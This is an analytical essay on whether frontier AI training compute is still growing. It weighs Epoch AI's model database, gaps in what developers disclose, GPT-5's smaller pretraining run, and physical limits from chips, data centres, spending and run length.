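Epoch AI's September 2025 table has training compute estimates for 22 models released that year. Stanford HAI counted at least 80 notable models from the United States and China in all of 2025, so probably fewer than half of those released by September had an estimate. Only three of the 22 models, Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5, have estimates above 10^26 FLOP. The table has no entry for GPT-5, o3, Claude 4 or Gemini 2.5. Its latest general-purpose model from Google is Gemini 1.5 Pro, from February 2024.

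The models most likely to be missing from the table are those of the leading closed developers. Developers that release their model weights usually publish the parameter count too, and most of their models are fairly small. Of the 22 models from 2025, 15 used less than a quarter of GPT-4's compute. xAI's very large runs are also easier to estimate, because it disclosed the types and numbers of chips in its Colossus data centres. The missing models could be larger or smaller than the ones in the table. Their absence makes the average notable model look smaller than it is, but it could bias the frontier trend in either direction, and forecasters can't correct for it without a known sampling rule.

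The missing disclosures matter most for the recent past. In July 2026, the largest known training run was still that of Grok 4, a year-old model trained with about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. If frontier compute had stopped growing with Grok 4, and developers released five more models of exactly its size between November 2025 and October 2026, adding these to the 42 earlier models would lower the fitted growth rate from 4.8 to 4.7 times a year. If the five models had instead continued upwards from Grok 4 at fivefold a year, the fitted rate would be 5.3. The published interval of four to six covers both. The rate since 2020 is therefore almost no help in telling whether training compute has grown since mid-2025.

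Forecasts of training compute also depend on disclosure. Epoch AI extrapolated that there would be around 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, but it counts only publicly announced models whose compute it can estimate. If disclosure keeps falling, Epoch could count far fewer than 30 even if developers train that many.

### From GPT-4.5 to GPT-5

Until GPT-5, each whole-number generation of GPT used about 100 times the compute of the one before. To continue that pattern, GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP of pretraining, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* Instead it very likely used less than GPT-4.5, which had come out a little over five months earlier. Some commentators concluded from this that scaling was over.

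According to Epoch AI, OpenAI had found a cheaper way to improve its models. Until 2024, developers typically used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for later training. New methods for training reasoning models made the later stage far more productive, and Epoch AI roughly estimates that they let a developer cut pretraining tenfold with no loss of performance. In its example, a developer could match a model that needed $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of later training by spending $20 million on pretraining and the same $2 million on later training.

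This explains why a smaller run was enough, but not why OpenAI didn't apply the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI ran out of time. Reinforcement learning on a larger model needs more experiments, more compute and more training tasks, and Anthropic was ahead in coding. Lower running costs may have been another reason. These are inferences about OpenAI's motives, and the company has not published the figures needed to test them.

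The evidence against a general plateau is better. xAI released Grok 4, with more than twice GPT-4.5's estimated compute, a month before GPT-5. OpenAI's spending on compute for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, though Epoch AI pieced these figures together from press reports. Epoch AI also found that final training runs, the ones the database records, used a minority of research compute at OpenAI and at two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. A final run can therefore shrink while the company's total compute grows.

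GPT-5's smaller run was one company's choice, made possible by a shift towards reinforcement learning. The shift could not hold down training compute for long. Epoch AI cites an estimate that compute for reinforcement learning was growing tenfold every four months. At that rate, it would rise from 1% of pretraining compute to match it in eight months, and if it kept growing that fast, total training compute would become much larger. Epoch AI therefore predicted that GPT-6 would use more compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI's pretraining loss fell in 2026, which fits that prediction but doesn't confirm it, because better algorithms also lower the loss.

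The example also shows that "training compute" has no sharp boundary. If a large model writes training data for a smaller one, it is unclear whether the large model's compute should count towards the smaller one's total. Including it could turn an apparent fall in training compute into a rise.

### Chips, buildings and spending

Even a secret training run is limited by the number of chips that have been made. Chip sales, construction sites and company accounts therefore provide evidence about training compute that doesn't depend on what developers disclose about their models.

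| Record | Growth per year | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5× | since 2024 |
| Largest single AI data centre | 3.3× | Aug 2024 – mid-2026 |
| Power capacity of OpenAI's data centres | about 3× | 2023 – 2025 |
| Anthropic's spending on compute | 4× | since 2023 |
| OpenAI's spending on compute | 3× | recent years |

The spending rates come from Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, which puts Anthropic's compute and infrastructure bill at nearly $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million for all of 2023. OpenAI disclosed that its power capacity was 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's compute grew faster than that, about fourfold a year, because newer chips do more computation per watt. OpenAI's compute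 was therefore growing fast in the year it trained GPT-5 with less compute than it had used for GPT-4.5.

These records rule out a plateau in total compute up to late 2026, but not a plateau in the size of the largest training run, since a company may use its chips for experiments or for serving customers instead.

They also limit how fast the largest run could have grown. In mid-2026 the largest data centre had the computing power of about 800,000 H100s. Using all of it for 120 days, with 16-bit arithmetic at 40% of peak speed, gives about 3.3 × 10^27 FLOP, or 6.6 times Grok 4. Fivefold annual growth from Grok 4 implies a run 8.8 times as large by November 2026, which would take about 160 days on that site. Tenfold growth implies one 22 times as large, which would take more than 400 days. That makes tenfold growth very unlikely but not impossible, since training in 8-bit arithmetic would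 halve these times and a developer could link several sites. The model records stop at Grok 4, so they can't exclude tenfold growth on their own.

The physical records have small samples too. Epoch AI fitted its trend for the largest data centre to ten observations, and it estimated most sites' capacity from satellite images, permits and company statements. When it added random errors of a realistic size to the data, the growth rate ranged from 2.3 to 5.1. The dataset covers only about 26% of the world's AI computing capacity, but Epoch AI looked for the largest sites first, so it is less likely to have missed a record-holder than an average site.

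Growth in chip sales has slowed, from about sixfold in 2023 to 2.5-fold a year since. Epoch AI sees hints of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between two generations of Nvidia chips. A forecaster with only this series would have the same problem telling continued exponential growth from a plateau as with the other series.

For AI compute, however, we know some of the limits without having to estimate them from the trend, as we would the ceiling of a fitted logistic curve. OpenAI and Anthropic together used perhaps 15 to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If their compute quadruples each year while the world's triples, their share grows by a third a year. A share of 20% would double in two and a half years and pass 80% within five. It can't exceed 100%, so their growth must eventually fall to the world's rate unless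 the world's speeds up.

Money sets a less definite limit. The largest cloud companies expect to spend nearly $700 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026, according to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026), though part of that buys leases and power contracts for later years. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported in June that the capital spending of five of these companies was on track to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. They can borrow to keep growing, but the growth then depends on lenders and investors. The spending is easy to forecast over short periods. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) compares a February projection of $155.1 billion for the first quarter with actual spending of $156.1 billion. That accuracy is weak evidence about 2028, by which time fourfold growth in frontier compute could require total spending to more than double every year from a base of about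 $1 trillion.

Epoch AI attributes the growth of frontier training compute since 2018, about 4.2-fold a year, to faster chips (1.4-fold), more chips (1.7-fold) and longer runs (1.5-fold). Runs can't keep getting longer, because a model that takes too long to train is out of date by the time it is finished. Epoch AI puts the sensible maximum at about nine months and expects frontier runs to reach it around 2027, with an interval from 2025 to 2029. If runs stopped getting longer, compute growth would fall to about 2.7-fold a year unless developers added chips faster.

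Construction schedules also point to a pause. In June 2026, Epoch AI expected no data centre to have much more capacity than xAI's Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. Someone who looked only at finished sites would see a plateau lasting more than a year. Epoch AI expected the largest data centre's capacity to return to its trend by early 2028, when two much larger sites, QTS Cedar Rapids and Meta Hyperion, were due to reach their planned capacity.
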